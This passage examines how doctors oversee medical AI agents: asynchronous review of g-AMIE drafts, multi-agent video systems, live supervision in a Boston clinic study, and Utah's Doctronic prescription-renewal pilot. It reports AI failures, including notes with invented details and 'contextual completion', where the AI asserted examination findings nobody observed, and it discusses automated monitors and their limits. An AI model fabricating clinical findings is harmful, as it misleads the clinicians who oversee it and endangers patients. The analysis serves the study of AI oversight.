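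The doctor sees the result in the "clinician cockpit", a web page that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, then send either the message or a standard reply asking for a follow-up consultation.

Zhang's reviewer sent the message, which recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera, a drug to reduce acid and a referral to a specialist. The doctor added a paragraph telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting came back before anyone had seen her, especially with blood or severe pain. This addition was valuable, and the agent should arguably have included it in the draft. The list of things to avoid still left out ibuprofen, although the transcript beside it mentioned the drug.

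### How g-AMIE compared with clinicians

The trial compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians. One was 20 primary care doctors with a median of 4.5 years of independent practice. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but often work under a doctor's supervision. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each group. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individualised advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message.

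Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years of experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They did not know who had done the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 independent doctors rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
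| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Note contained invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer found the review experience fair or better | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Evaluators rated the whole consultation favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

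The evaluators found that the doctors had definitely given individualised advice in 15% of scenarios, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5%, and g-AMIE in none. One doctor told a pregnant patient with epilepsy, before any reviewer had seen the case, that blood tests were on order and that adjusting her dose was important. But Stutz and Harris (2025) point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that these results come from a single rating per case, on a question that raters had often disagreed about before.

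g-AMIE also asked more of the questions that the scenario writers considered important for detecting serious conditions. It covered 64.2% of these "red flags", while the human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. The paper doesn't label those two figures, but it says that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better than the doctors at eliciting information, so the higher one is probably theirs. A good clinician wouldn't ask every question on such a list. Still, g-AMIE missed more than a third of them, and the reviewer had no way to ask the patient about the rest without requesting a new consultation.

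g-AMIE's differential diagnosis included the correct condition in 91.7% of scenarios. The figures for diagnosis come from a Gemini model that compared each answer with the scenario's answer key. Gemini also powers g-AMIE, so the model might have favoured answers worded in its own style. The independent doctors rated g-AMIE's diagnoses above those of both human groups, so the ranking is probably right even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

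g-AMIE's lead was much smaller for the plans. By Gemini's count, its plans contained 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, compared with 32.9% and 34.1% for the human groups. The scores suggest that every group left a lot out, though a plan can omit some of these steps and still be reasonable. g-AMIE was particularly good at choosing tests, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at arranging follow-up. All three groups sometimes failed to escalate a patient who needed more than a text consultation.

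Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. They designed the workflow around what an AI system does well, and nobody trained the clinicians to use it. Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis while they ask questions, so telling the doctors to keep the diagnosis to themselves may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation. Doctors also rarely consult by typing. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more years of experience than the doctors, which might help explain why they did better, though the study found no clear effect of experience within their group. Stutz and Harris write that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably and doesn't show that g-AMIE is superior to them.

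The patients were also easier than real ones in some respects. Actors played them from scripts with known answers, and the 60 scenarios don't reflect the mix of people who visit a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

### How much time the review saved

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, in which primary care doctors interviewed actors without g-AMIE's restrictions. That study used different doctors and 159 scenarios of its own, so the 40% is a rough estimate. Doctors would probably also finish a consultation sooner by talking than by typing, which would reduce the saving in an ordinary clinic.

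Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews after the trial, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They were writing for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff.

Better drafts may not shorten the review by much, because the doctor still has to check them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-written drafts as about as good as their own work but did not report saving significant time. They were accountable for the reports, so they had to verify even the accurate ones in full. A g-AMIE reviewer who did the same would have to read the transcript as well as the note. Skipping the transcript would save time, but the reviewer would lose the best chance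 of catching an error.

### Why the doctors' edits rarely helped

The review is meant to let an experienced doctor improve g-AMIE's draft, but the reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of 60 scenarios. They reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43.

The 93.3% includes drafts that were already right, so it is not a failure rate. The 13 cases that got worse are more troubling. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split as uneven as 13 to four would happen only about 5% of the time. But a highly rated draft has more room to fall than to rise, so harmless edits combined with inconsistent ratings could produce some of the imbalance. Vedadi and colleagues mention a related possibility, regression towards the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to drop when measured again.

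The reviewers may simply have had little left to correct. They used the same cockpit for the human groups' drafts and improved the diagnosis more often there, in 20% of the doctors' cases and 16.7% of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those drafts also contained more errors:

| Who did the interview | Wrong top diagnosis (of 60) | Diagnosis improved by edits (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
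| g-AMIE | 11 | 4 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 22 | 10 |
| Early-career doctors | 28 | 12 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. For each group, the number of improvements is between 36% and 45% of the number of wrong diagnoses. The comparison is rough, because Gemini judged which diagnoses were wrong and doctors judged which had improved, and some improvements may have been to lists that already had the right condition at the top. Still, it suggests that reviewers fixed g-AMIE's errors about as well as the other groups' and had fewer to fix. By the earlier formula for review, if drafts are right 49 times out of 60, the share of wrong answers a doctor corrects must be about four and a half times the share of right answers the doctor spoils to keep accuracy from falling.

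This explanation works for diagnoses but not for plans, which needed plenty of correction. The evaluators considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios. In another 43.3%, they said the reviewer hadn't edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7%, they said there wasn't enough information to decide. Edits generally improved the follow-up arrangements but worsened the choice of tests, the part g-AMIE had done best.

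The doctors may have been weak reviewers. They had no training in the task, and Zhang's ibuprofen shows that a reviewer could miss a relevant fact that was on the screen. But they did not simply approve whatever they saw, as one would expect if automation bias were the main problem. In 45% of g-AMIE's cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message to the patient. They also consistently corrected details that the agent had invented. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which made an inflamed gallbladder seem less likely than it was. A doctor can catch this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript. Judging whether a plan needs another test is harder, and experienced doctors may disagree about it.

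In the cockpit, a reviewer who was worried about a patient could only send the message or request another consultation. Doctors interviewed afterwards wanted to be able to phone the patient, order blood tests or scans, and send someone straight to emergency care. They also complained that g-AMIE presented the patient's story as one long paragraph and that the cockpit didn't show whether the patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic, which affects which plan is sensible.

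The method of editing can also matter. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and changed others by giving the model instructions. Direct editing was precise but laborious, while giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. g-AMIE's reviewers edited directly, and its long notes gave them more text to work through. All the reviewers used the same interface, so it can't fully explain why edits helped g-AMIE's diagnoses less often than the humans'.

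The result may also partly reflect what the evaluators preferred. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the differential diagnosis. An evaluator looking for a complete record might mark that down, even if a busy colleague might welcome it. Evaluators judged the diagnosis with an answer key that listed the probable condition and plausible alternatives, so a reviewer who sensibly removed an unlikely condition could lose marks if it was on the key. Vedadi and colleagues also cite a study of emergency departments in which agreement among raters of clinical notes fell sharply once scribes were writing them, so the usual ways of judging notes may not work well for AI drafts either.

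Sorting the edits by purpose would help to settle this. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines clinicians' changes to AI-written hospital summaries, separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one person's style or threshold for including a detail. The drop in ratings in the g-AMIE study would be a serious problem if reviewers were deleting correct diagnoses, but it would have little bearing on patient safety if most of the harmful edits were matters of style. The eye doctors studied by Sharma and colleagues most often edited to adapt general answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. Such changes can't earn credit when edits are graded against an answer key for an imaginary patient in no particular clinic.

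Edits to the diagnoses rarely helped, most likely because there were few errors to correct, and some of the apparent harm could reflect the evaluators' preferences. For plans, the more likely problem is that untrained reviewers had to make difficult judgements from a transcript and couldn't quickly ask the patient anything. Doctors could spend less time rewriting diagnoses that the agent usually gets right, and more time deciding which patients need a phone call, an examination or an ambulance.

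Google has not yet shown whether asynchronous review works better with real patients. In its first clinic study of AMIE, a doctor watched every conversation live. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) mentions asynchronous review only in connection with the simulations.

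## Agents that talk with patients while a doctor supervises

g-AMIE keeps its advice back until a doctor has approved it. Other Google agents answer patients directly, by text or out loud, and a doctor can't edit a sentence that the patient has already heard. That leaves weaker kinds of control. A second agent can steer the one that is talking, and a doctor can watch and interrupt, or correct mistakes once the conversation is over. Google has built the first kind into two systems for video calls, and has tried the other two with real patients at a clinic in Boston.

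### A fast agent and a slow one

Language models tend to handle hard problems better when they take time to work through them before answering, but a patient on a video call expects a reply within a few seconds. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that no single agent can currently keep up the conversation, reason carefully and follow the video at once. Google therefore gives these jobs to different agents.

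AI co-clinician, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, has two agents, which Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) call the Talker and the Clinical Planner in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. The Talker sees and hears the patient and replies. The Planner never speaks to the patient. It tracks the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the questions still to ask, and sends the Talker instructions. In one simulated visit, the patient had myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly. When the patient confirmed seeing double, the Planner added a goal of inspecting the eyes, and the Talker stopped asking questions and began an examination. The Planner kept that goal active over several turns while the Talker asked the patient to look in different directions, one after another.

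Google DeepMind's announcement, *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), also presents the Planner as a safeguard that keeps the Talker "within safe clinical boundaries". But the Planner sets goals and redirects the Talker, so it mostly affects what the Talker says next, whereas g-AMIE's guardrail agent could rewrite a reply before the patient saw it.

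The video version of AMIE, from August 2026, adds a third agent. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, describe what each one does:

| Agent | What it does on its own | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talker | Speaks to the patient, and stops if the patient interrupts | Sees only the last five seconds of video and has little time to reason |
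| Planner | Updates the possible diagnoses, the treatment plan and the goals, such as telling the patient when to seek urgent care | Reasons in depth at most once every ten seconds and can't speak to the patient |
| Perception agent | Reviews longer stretches of video and sound, and keeps a list of signs such as a cough | Can't speak to the patient |

The co-clinician's agents worked one after the other, with an average delay of 21.4 seconds per turn in Nagda and colleagues' automated tests. AMIE's agents work in parallel, which cut the delay to 2.6 seconds. However, the Talker answers from the Planner's latest conclusions, which may not yet include what the patient has just said. If a patient with a sore shoulder mentions chest pain, the first reply may come before the Planner has reconsidered the case. Nagda and colleagues try to reduce this problem by keeping the Planner's goals broad,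 so that they seldom change, and by instructing the Talker to handle mismatches. A human supervisor is far slower than the Planner and cannot approve each reply at that speed.

### "Triadic care"

Google DeepMind hopes to develop what it calls "triadic care", in which an AI agent helps the patient "under the clinical authority of their physician". The agent would talk to patients and look up evidence for the doctor. Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that when they tested the agent's ability to look up evidence on 98 realistic primary care questions, it made no critical error in 97.

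The proposal for triadic care is a hypothesis about where medicine is heading. It does not specify whether the doctor would listen to the conversation, read a summary of it or be on call. This choice determines how much authority the doctor really has. A doctor who is listening can stop a dangerous instruction, but one who reads the summary that evening can only phone the patient.

The co-clinician trial didn't test supervision either, because the AI saw its patients without a doctor and the doctors saw theirs without the AI. The results therefore indicate which errors a supervisor would need to catch, but not how often they would catch them.

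### The co-clinician trial

Ten resident physicians, doctors still in specialist training, played the patients. They acted out each of 20 scenarios four times, once each with AI co-clinician, one of three experienced primary care doctors, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and a version of the co-clinician that had no Planner. A second resident repeated ten of the scenarios, bringing the total to 120 visits, 30 with the doctors and 30 with each of the three AI systems. Right after each visit, the resident scored it against a checklist written for that scenario.

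| Share of checklist points | Doctors | AI co-clinician | Co-clinician without Planner | GPT-Realtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | 92% | 92% | 57% | 55% |
| Taking the history | 93% | 80% | 37% | 48% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Treatment | 88% | 69% | 22% | 43% |
| Checking for red flags | 87% | 67% | 18% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 9% | 18% |
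| Whole checklist | 85% | 69% | 25% | 35% |

In its announcement, Google DeepMind emphasises that the AI matched or beat the doctors in 68 of 140 comparisons, which covered seven skills in each of 20 scenarios. The AI did better in 19, tied in 49 and did worse in 72, so the doctors did better in about four-fifths of the comparisons that were not ties.

Without the Planner, visits were shorter and the AI more often left the diagnosis for a doctor to make in person. The comparison with GPT-Realtime is less informative because that model can't process continuous video and had to request still images from the call.

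The co-clinician did some physical examinations surprisingly well. It noticed that a patient with asthma was holding an inhaler too far from the mouth, and coached the patient to use it correctly. It also had a patient who complained of back pain lift an arm in a standard test, and found a shoulder injury. In other visits, it asked a patient to "follow my finger", which was impossible because it has no finger, and did not properly screen a patient with depression for self-harm.

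Two of the failures would be especially hard for a supervisor to notice. In one, which Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion," the AI reported examination findings that nobody had observed, because they fitted the disease it suspected. When an actor played a patient with pancreatitis, the AI misread where the pain was and inferred a sign called rebound tenderness without checking for it. A doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt such a plausible finding. Even someone watching live would have to remember which tests the patient had done to notice the error.

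The other problem is that the AI sounded just as polished when it skipped important questions. The human doctors became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition, which gives a listener a hint that something is wrong. The AI scored 82% for the general quality of its management plans, against 90% for the doctors, but only 39% for asking about past illnesses, against 93%.

The residents did the scoring, and they knew when they were talking to a doctor, though not which AI they were talking to otherwise. This might have favoured the doctors. The doctors also knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, so they may have been more thorough than usual.

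### Whether the August study changes the result

Four months later, the video version of AMIE outperformed the doctors it was tested against. Fifteen professional actors played the patients in 100 new scenarios. They played each scenario once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text and once with one of ten primary care doctors by video. A separate panel of 20 doctors graded the recordings. AMIE earned 83% of the checklist points by video, and the doctors earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the doctors. On observation and physical examination, the co-clinician's weakest area, AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%.

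AMIE's 27-point lead can't be compared directly with its earlier 22-point deficit, because the scenarios, actors, graders and checklists had all changed. The doctors' own examination score was 26 points lower than in the first trial, so either these doctors examined patients less thoroughly or the new checklists required more. Nagda and colleagues observed that the doctors often relied on questions instead of guiding patients through tests, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. The researchers also acknowledged that it isn't clear how many of AMIE's extra tests a patient needs. The text version of AMIE, which couldn't see patients, was about as accurate at diagnosis as the version that could.

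The study weakens the claim that AI can't conduct a competent examination by video. It provides less evidence about red flags, because the new checklists didn't score them separately, and graders noted some visits in which AMIE failed to advise patients about warning signs. In separate automated tests, the system recognised only 3% of cases of nystagmus (a flickering movement of the eyes), 24% of tremors and 29% of signs of mood. When one actor moved the wrong knee during an examination, AMIE didn't detect the mistake. It couldn't have interrupted anyway, because it speaks only after the patient's turn has ended.

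Nagda and colleagues write that the system isn't ready for use with patients. As in the first trial, no doctor supervised it.

### A doctor watching every chat

The best evidence on live supervision comes from an older, text-only version of AMIE. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent, non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, it gave them a list of possible diagnoses at the end and, if they asked, next steps that their doctor might want to discuss.

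One of seven internal medicine doctors watched each chat from start to finish. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the supervisor kept their own camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- the conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress
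- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong. The supervisor could leave smaller errors until then, so the patient might believe a false statement for some minutes but would hear the correction before the call ended.

No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made clarifying or correcting remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. After *The Lancet* published the study in October, Live Well News reported in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) that supervisors had corrected or added to up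 to six chats.

A hundred chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers, though. Even if 3% of all such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 (0.97 to the hundredth power). The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two more patients raised a pregnancy or mental health concern during their chats, having given a different reason for the appointment. The researchers didn't count them among the 100, but a public service would meet such patients regularly.

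Speed and reasoning conflicted here too. After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the team switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality.

### What the treating doctor received

The doctor who saw the patient was never the one who had watched the chat. Research staff emailed the treating doctor the transcript and an automatic summary, including the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the researchers kept it for comparison and showed it to neither doctor nor patient. If a resident saw the patient, the resident got the email but the senior doctor supervising the visit did not.

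Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to read the material. The patients in those 16 visits had heard the agent's list of possible diagnoses, but their doctors started the visit without knowing what was on it. Doctors found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of the other 44 visits, and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of the 44. Several compared it to a third-year medical student's notes, and said the visit had shifted from gathering facts to checking them.

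That influence could be good or bad. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, but its first suggestion was right for only 55. Some supervisors worried that doctors would anchor on AMIE's suggestions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients got better care than they would have without AMIE. Alphabet funded this study and both video studies.

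### What could replace constant watching

Watching consultations live takes up most of the time that the agent is supposed to save. In the August study, AMIE's video consultations lasted 8.9 minutes on average and the doctors' lasted 9.3. A doctor who watched a whole AMIE consultation would save about 20 seconds compared with doing the consultation, and would lose that in the conversation afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues call their arrangement resource intensive but a possible gold standard. Live supervision may still be worthwhile during a trial, but a clinic that is short of doctors couldn't run it every day.

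The arrangement also affected who could take part, because patients needed a computer that could share its screen, and supervisors often had to help them with logins and permissions. Just over half of the participants were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Supervisors who never need to stop a chat may also become less attentive, as doctors may after reading many correct drafts in a row.

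Software could save doctors time by watching all the chats and calling a doctor to the worrying ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 chats need a doctor, and that the software catches 90% of those but raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. Doctors would look at 585 chats instead of 10,000. They would find 90 of the 100 patients who needed them, but nobody would see the other ten in time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those ten, and on whether the software's real error rates are close to these. The Boston study can't supply those rates because it had no stopped chats. Researchers could estimate them by running the monitor silently while doctors still watch, and by having actors present rare emergencies. A monitor built on the same model as the Talker would probably miss some of the things the Talker misses.

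Other companies have limited what their agents may do, as Google did with g-AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues mention Hippocratic AI, whose agents handle only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to nurses. Staff monitor the responses of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if a response is inappropriate.

For a text chat before an appointment, the most practical replacement may be to keep the conversation afterwards without having a clinician watch the chat live. A clinician who read the transcript within minutes could probably have made all three of the remarks that Brodeur and colleagues describe. The reading would have to be that prompt because a patient who may have an emergency can't wait five days for the appointment. The clinic would also have to make sure that somebody read the transcript, since the treating doctors in the study often didn't.

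Video calls are harder to review from a transcript, because it doesn't show whether the patient moved the correct knee. Shah and colleagues suggest making agents label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, with a time stamp linking to the evidence. A doctor could then check the ten seconds of video behind a crucial finding without watching the whole call. They still want strict human oversight for now, and caution against moving to a looser arrangement in which a doctor only monitors the system.

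Google is running a larger randomised study of AI in virtual care across the United States with Included Health, a virtual care provider. Palepu and Schaekermann mention no results from it yet.

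## Prescription renewals without a doctor's prior review: Utah's pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a company called Doctronic to renew their prescriptions through software agents. The state's pilot is meant to end with no doctor looking at most cases, whereas in Google's Boston study a doctor watched every conversation between the agent and a patient. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews it afterwards, and in the third, doctors see only a sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so most of the evidence about it comes from renewals that needed a doctor's approval.

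State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an office that can suspend some rules for companies that want to test AI products, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, the named prescriber could therefore be a doctor who never saw the request.

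The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as a strong painkiller. The agreement's list covers 192 medicines, mostly common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, the two anticoagulants considered for the invented 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and failing kidneys.

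### A renewal, step by step

Suppose this man lives in Utah and has been taking rivaroxaban 20 mg for a year. Doctronic's proposal, Schedule B of the agreement, describes a "multi-agent AI system" but doesn't list the agents or their roles. The company's page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), mentions more than 100 specialised agents. The steps the agents follow are clearer.

The system confirms that he is in Utah, and an outside company checks his identity. He photographs the label or the bottle, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the patient name with his. If the software can't make a match, he gets an email address for technical support. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. His data match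 because nobody has changed his dose.

An agent then interviews him. The agreement divides the assessment into eight parts, and most depend on what he remembers and chooses to mention.

| Part of the assessment | Main source, without a health record |
| --- | --- |
| Drug name, dose, frequency and how he takes it | Label and pharmacy data |
| Condition it treats | Patient |
| Whether it is working | Patient |
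| New side effects | Patient |
| Interactions with other medicines and supplements | Pharmacy data for prescriptions, patient for the rest |
| Recent illness, and whether he has had the right blood tests | Patient |
| Allergies | Patient |
| Symptoms linked to the drug or the condition | Patient |

The man can report that he had a blood test last week, but he may not know that his creatinine has risen to 1.4. He may not think of supermarket ibuprofen as a medicine, and if he doesn't mention it, Doctronic can't screen it for interactions using its commercial drug database.

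Finally, the system compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it. It is supposed to escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. A language model does a second check of every conversation, but it uses the same answers, so it can't supply the patient's weight if that is missing.

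The pharmacist is a better safeguard against missing facts. Every renewal arrives with a notice that it came from an AI, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. That helps only if pharmacists have time to do it, and the agreement allows them to intervene but doesn't require them to examine anyone.

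This man could pass every check and get another 90 days of the 20 mg tablets even if the dose no longer suits his kidneys. The label and the pharmacy data confirm only that he has the prescription he is renewing.

### Which 250 come first

Published accounts disagree about how much prior review the pilot requires. The agreement requires a doctor to approve every renewal "for the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes the requirement the same way. But *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and other outlets have repeated the per-class figure.

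The signed agreement therefore guarantees prior review for 250 patients overall. Counting by class seems to be a stricter practice that Doctronic adopted or described later, and the agreement lets the Office's director approve changes in writing. The pilot's slow progress fits the stricter count, since an overall count of 250 patients would probably have ended the first phase well before August. But the state can also hold the pilot in its first phase for safety reasons, so the slow progress doesn't prove that the stricter count was used.

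The difference matters a great deal for the less common drugs. Spread over 192 medicines, 250 patients average little more than one per medicine, so doctors might never see a renewal for some of them. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and anticoagulants. If Doctronic counts by those classes, doctors would approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last class moved to the next stage, including 250 in the class that contains rivaroxaban.

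Even 250 reviews in one class can easily miss an uncommon danger. If one renewal in 500 would seriously harm the patient, there is a 61% chance (0.998^250) that the 250 would include no such case.

Accounts of the second phase differ too. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone out. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. For every 1,000 renewals, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000, a large difference in the first phase in which patients receive drugs without a doctor's prior approval.

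The agreement also doesn't specify how well the pilot must do on its "benchmarks", such as how often doctors agree with the AI, before moving to the next phase. Utah officials have said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before it starts the next, but they will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

### The medical board asks for a halt

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signers argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

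The state refused the next day. The heads of the two agencies involved replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They pointed out that the board's role is advisory and complained that it had produced its letter outside a public meeting. They also offered to share data with board members and consult them about future pilots.

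The state's main reason, that a doctor was still reviewing renewals in April, applied only to the first phase. It did not address the board's worry, which was about renewals without a doctor once that review ended. The state's better argument was that it could stop or change the pilot at any time, based on the monthly reports Doctronic must submit.

It is partly unclear how much medical advice the state took beforehand. The officials wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan and suggested numerous changes, many of which went into the pilot. They didn't disclose those experts' overall conclusions, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the pilot. Alan Smith, the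 family physician who chairs the licensing board, told KUER that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety, but did not ask Utah to stop the pilot. It warned that agreement between the AI and its reviewers isn't enough evidence by itself, because a reviewer may miss the same problem as the AI or trust the AI too much. By August the Office and the licensing board had set up a joint working group.

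### Deciding without the health record

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues described the design's central weakness in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 31 August): "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. A rule based on creatinine clearance, for example, cannot work if the system doesn't have that value.

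The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It acknowledged that pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected but leave out kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A doctor may have told the patient to stop a drug that still looks active in the data. The Office also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is the kind of care Doctronic handles.

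The Office compared three policies on patient health records. The strictest would require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or to give the patient a free video appointment and start its own record. The loosest would change nothing. The Office recommended the third, in which Doctronic encourages patients to share their record or book the free appointment, but lets them decline both and asks those who do for their reasons.

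Its main argument for leniency was that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests without looking closely at recent blood tests, telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. A strict rule would also shut out people whose records are hard to obtain, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Patients refused a renewal may run out of medication they need, such as blood-pressure tablets.

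The comparison has limits, some of which the Office recognised. An emergency refill is a temporary measure, normally for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the customer. An emergency doctor may also lack the record but can examine the patient. The closest comparison is with doctors working through a queue of refill requests, but the Office had no precise national figures on how carefully they do this. A hurried doctor may overlook a worrying blood test in the record, but an agent without access to the test will always miss it unless the patient brings it up.

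The Office also argued that the drugs most in need of monitoring weren't on the list, but the same memorandum undermines that claim. It proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots. It also proposed a recent blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone and the removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Metformin is also on the list, though the memorandum gives it as an example of a drug for which kidney results are relevant.

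Those proposals would help the man with atrial fibrillation more than the general encouragement to share a record. Before each renewal, an agent would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and newly started drugs such as ibuprofen, and would refer him to a doctor if he answered "yes" to any question. His first renewal would last only 30 days. He would then see a doctor at about day 90 to have his kidneys and his need for the drug reassessed, and twice a year after that. Somebody would also have to weigh him at the visit, because his recorded weight is out of date and the new creatinine result alone wouldn't be enough to correct his dose.

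### What the reported results mean

In its proposal, Doctronic originally based its case for the pilot on a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Planning urgent care for a new complaint takes different skills from noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

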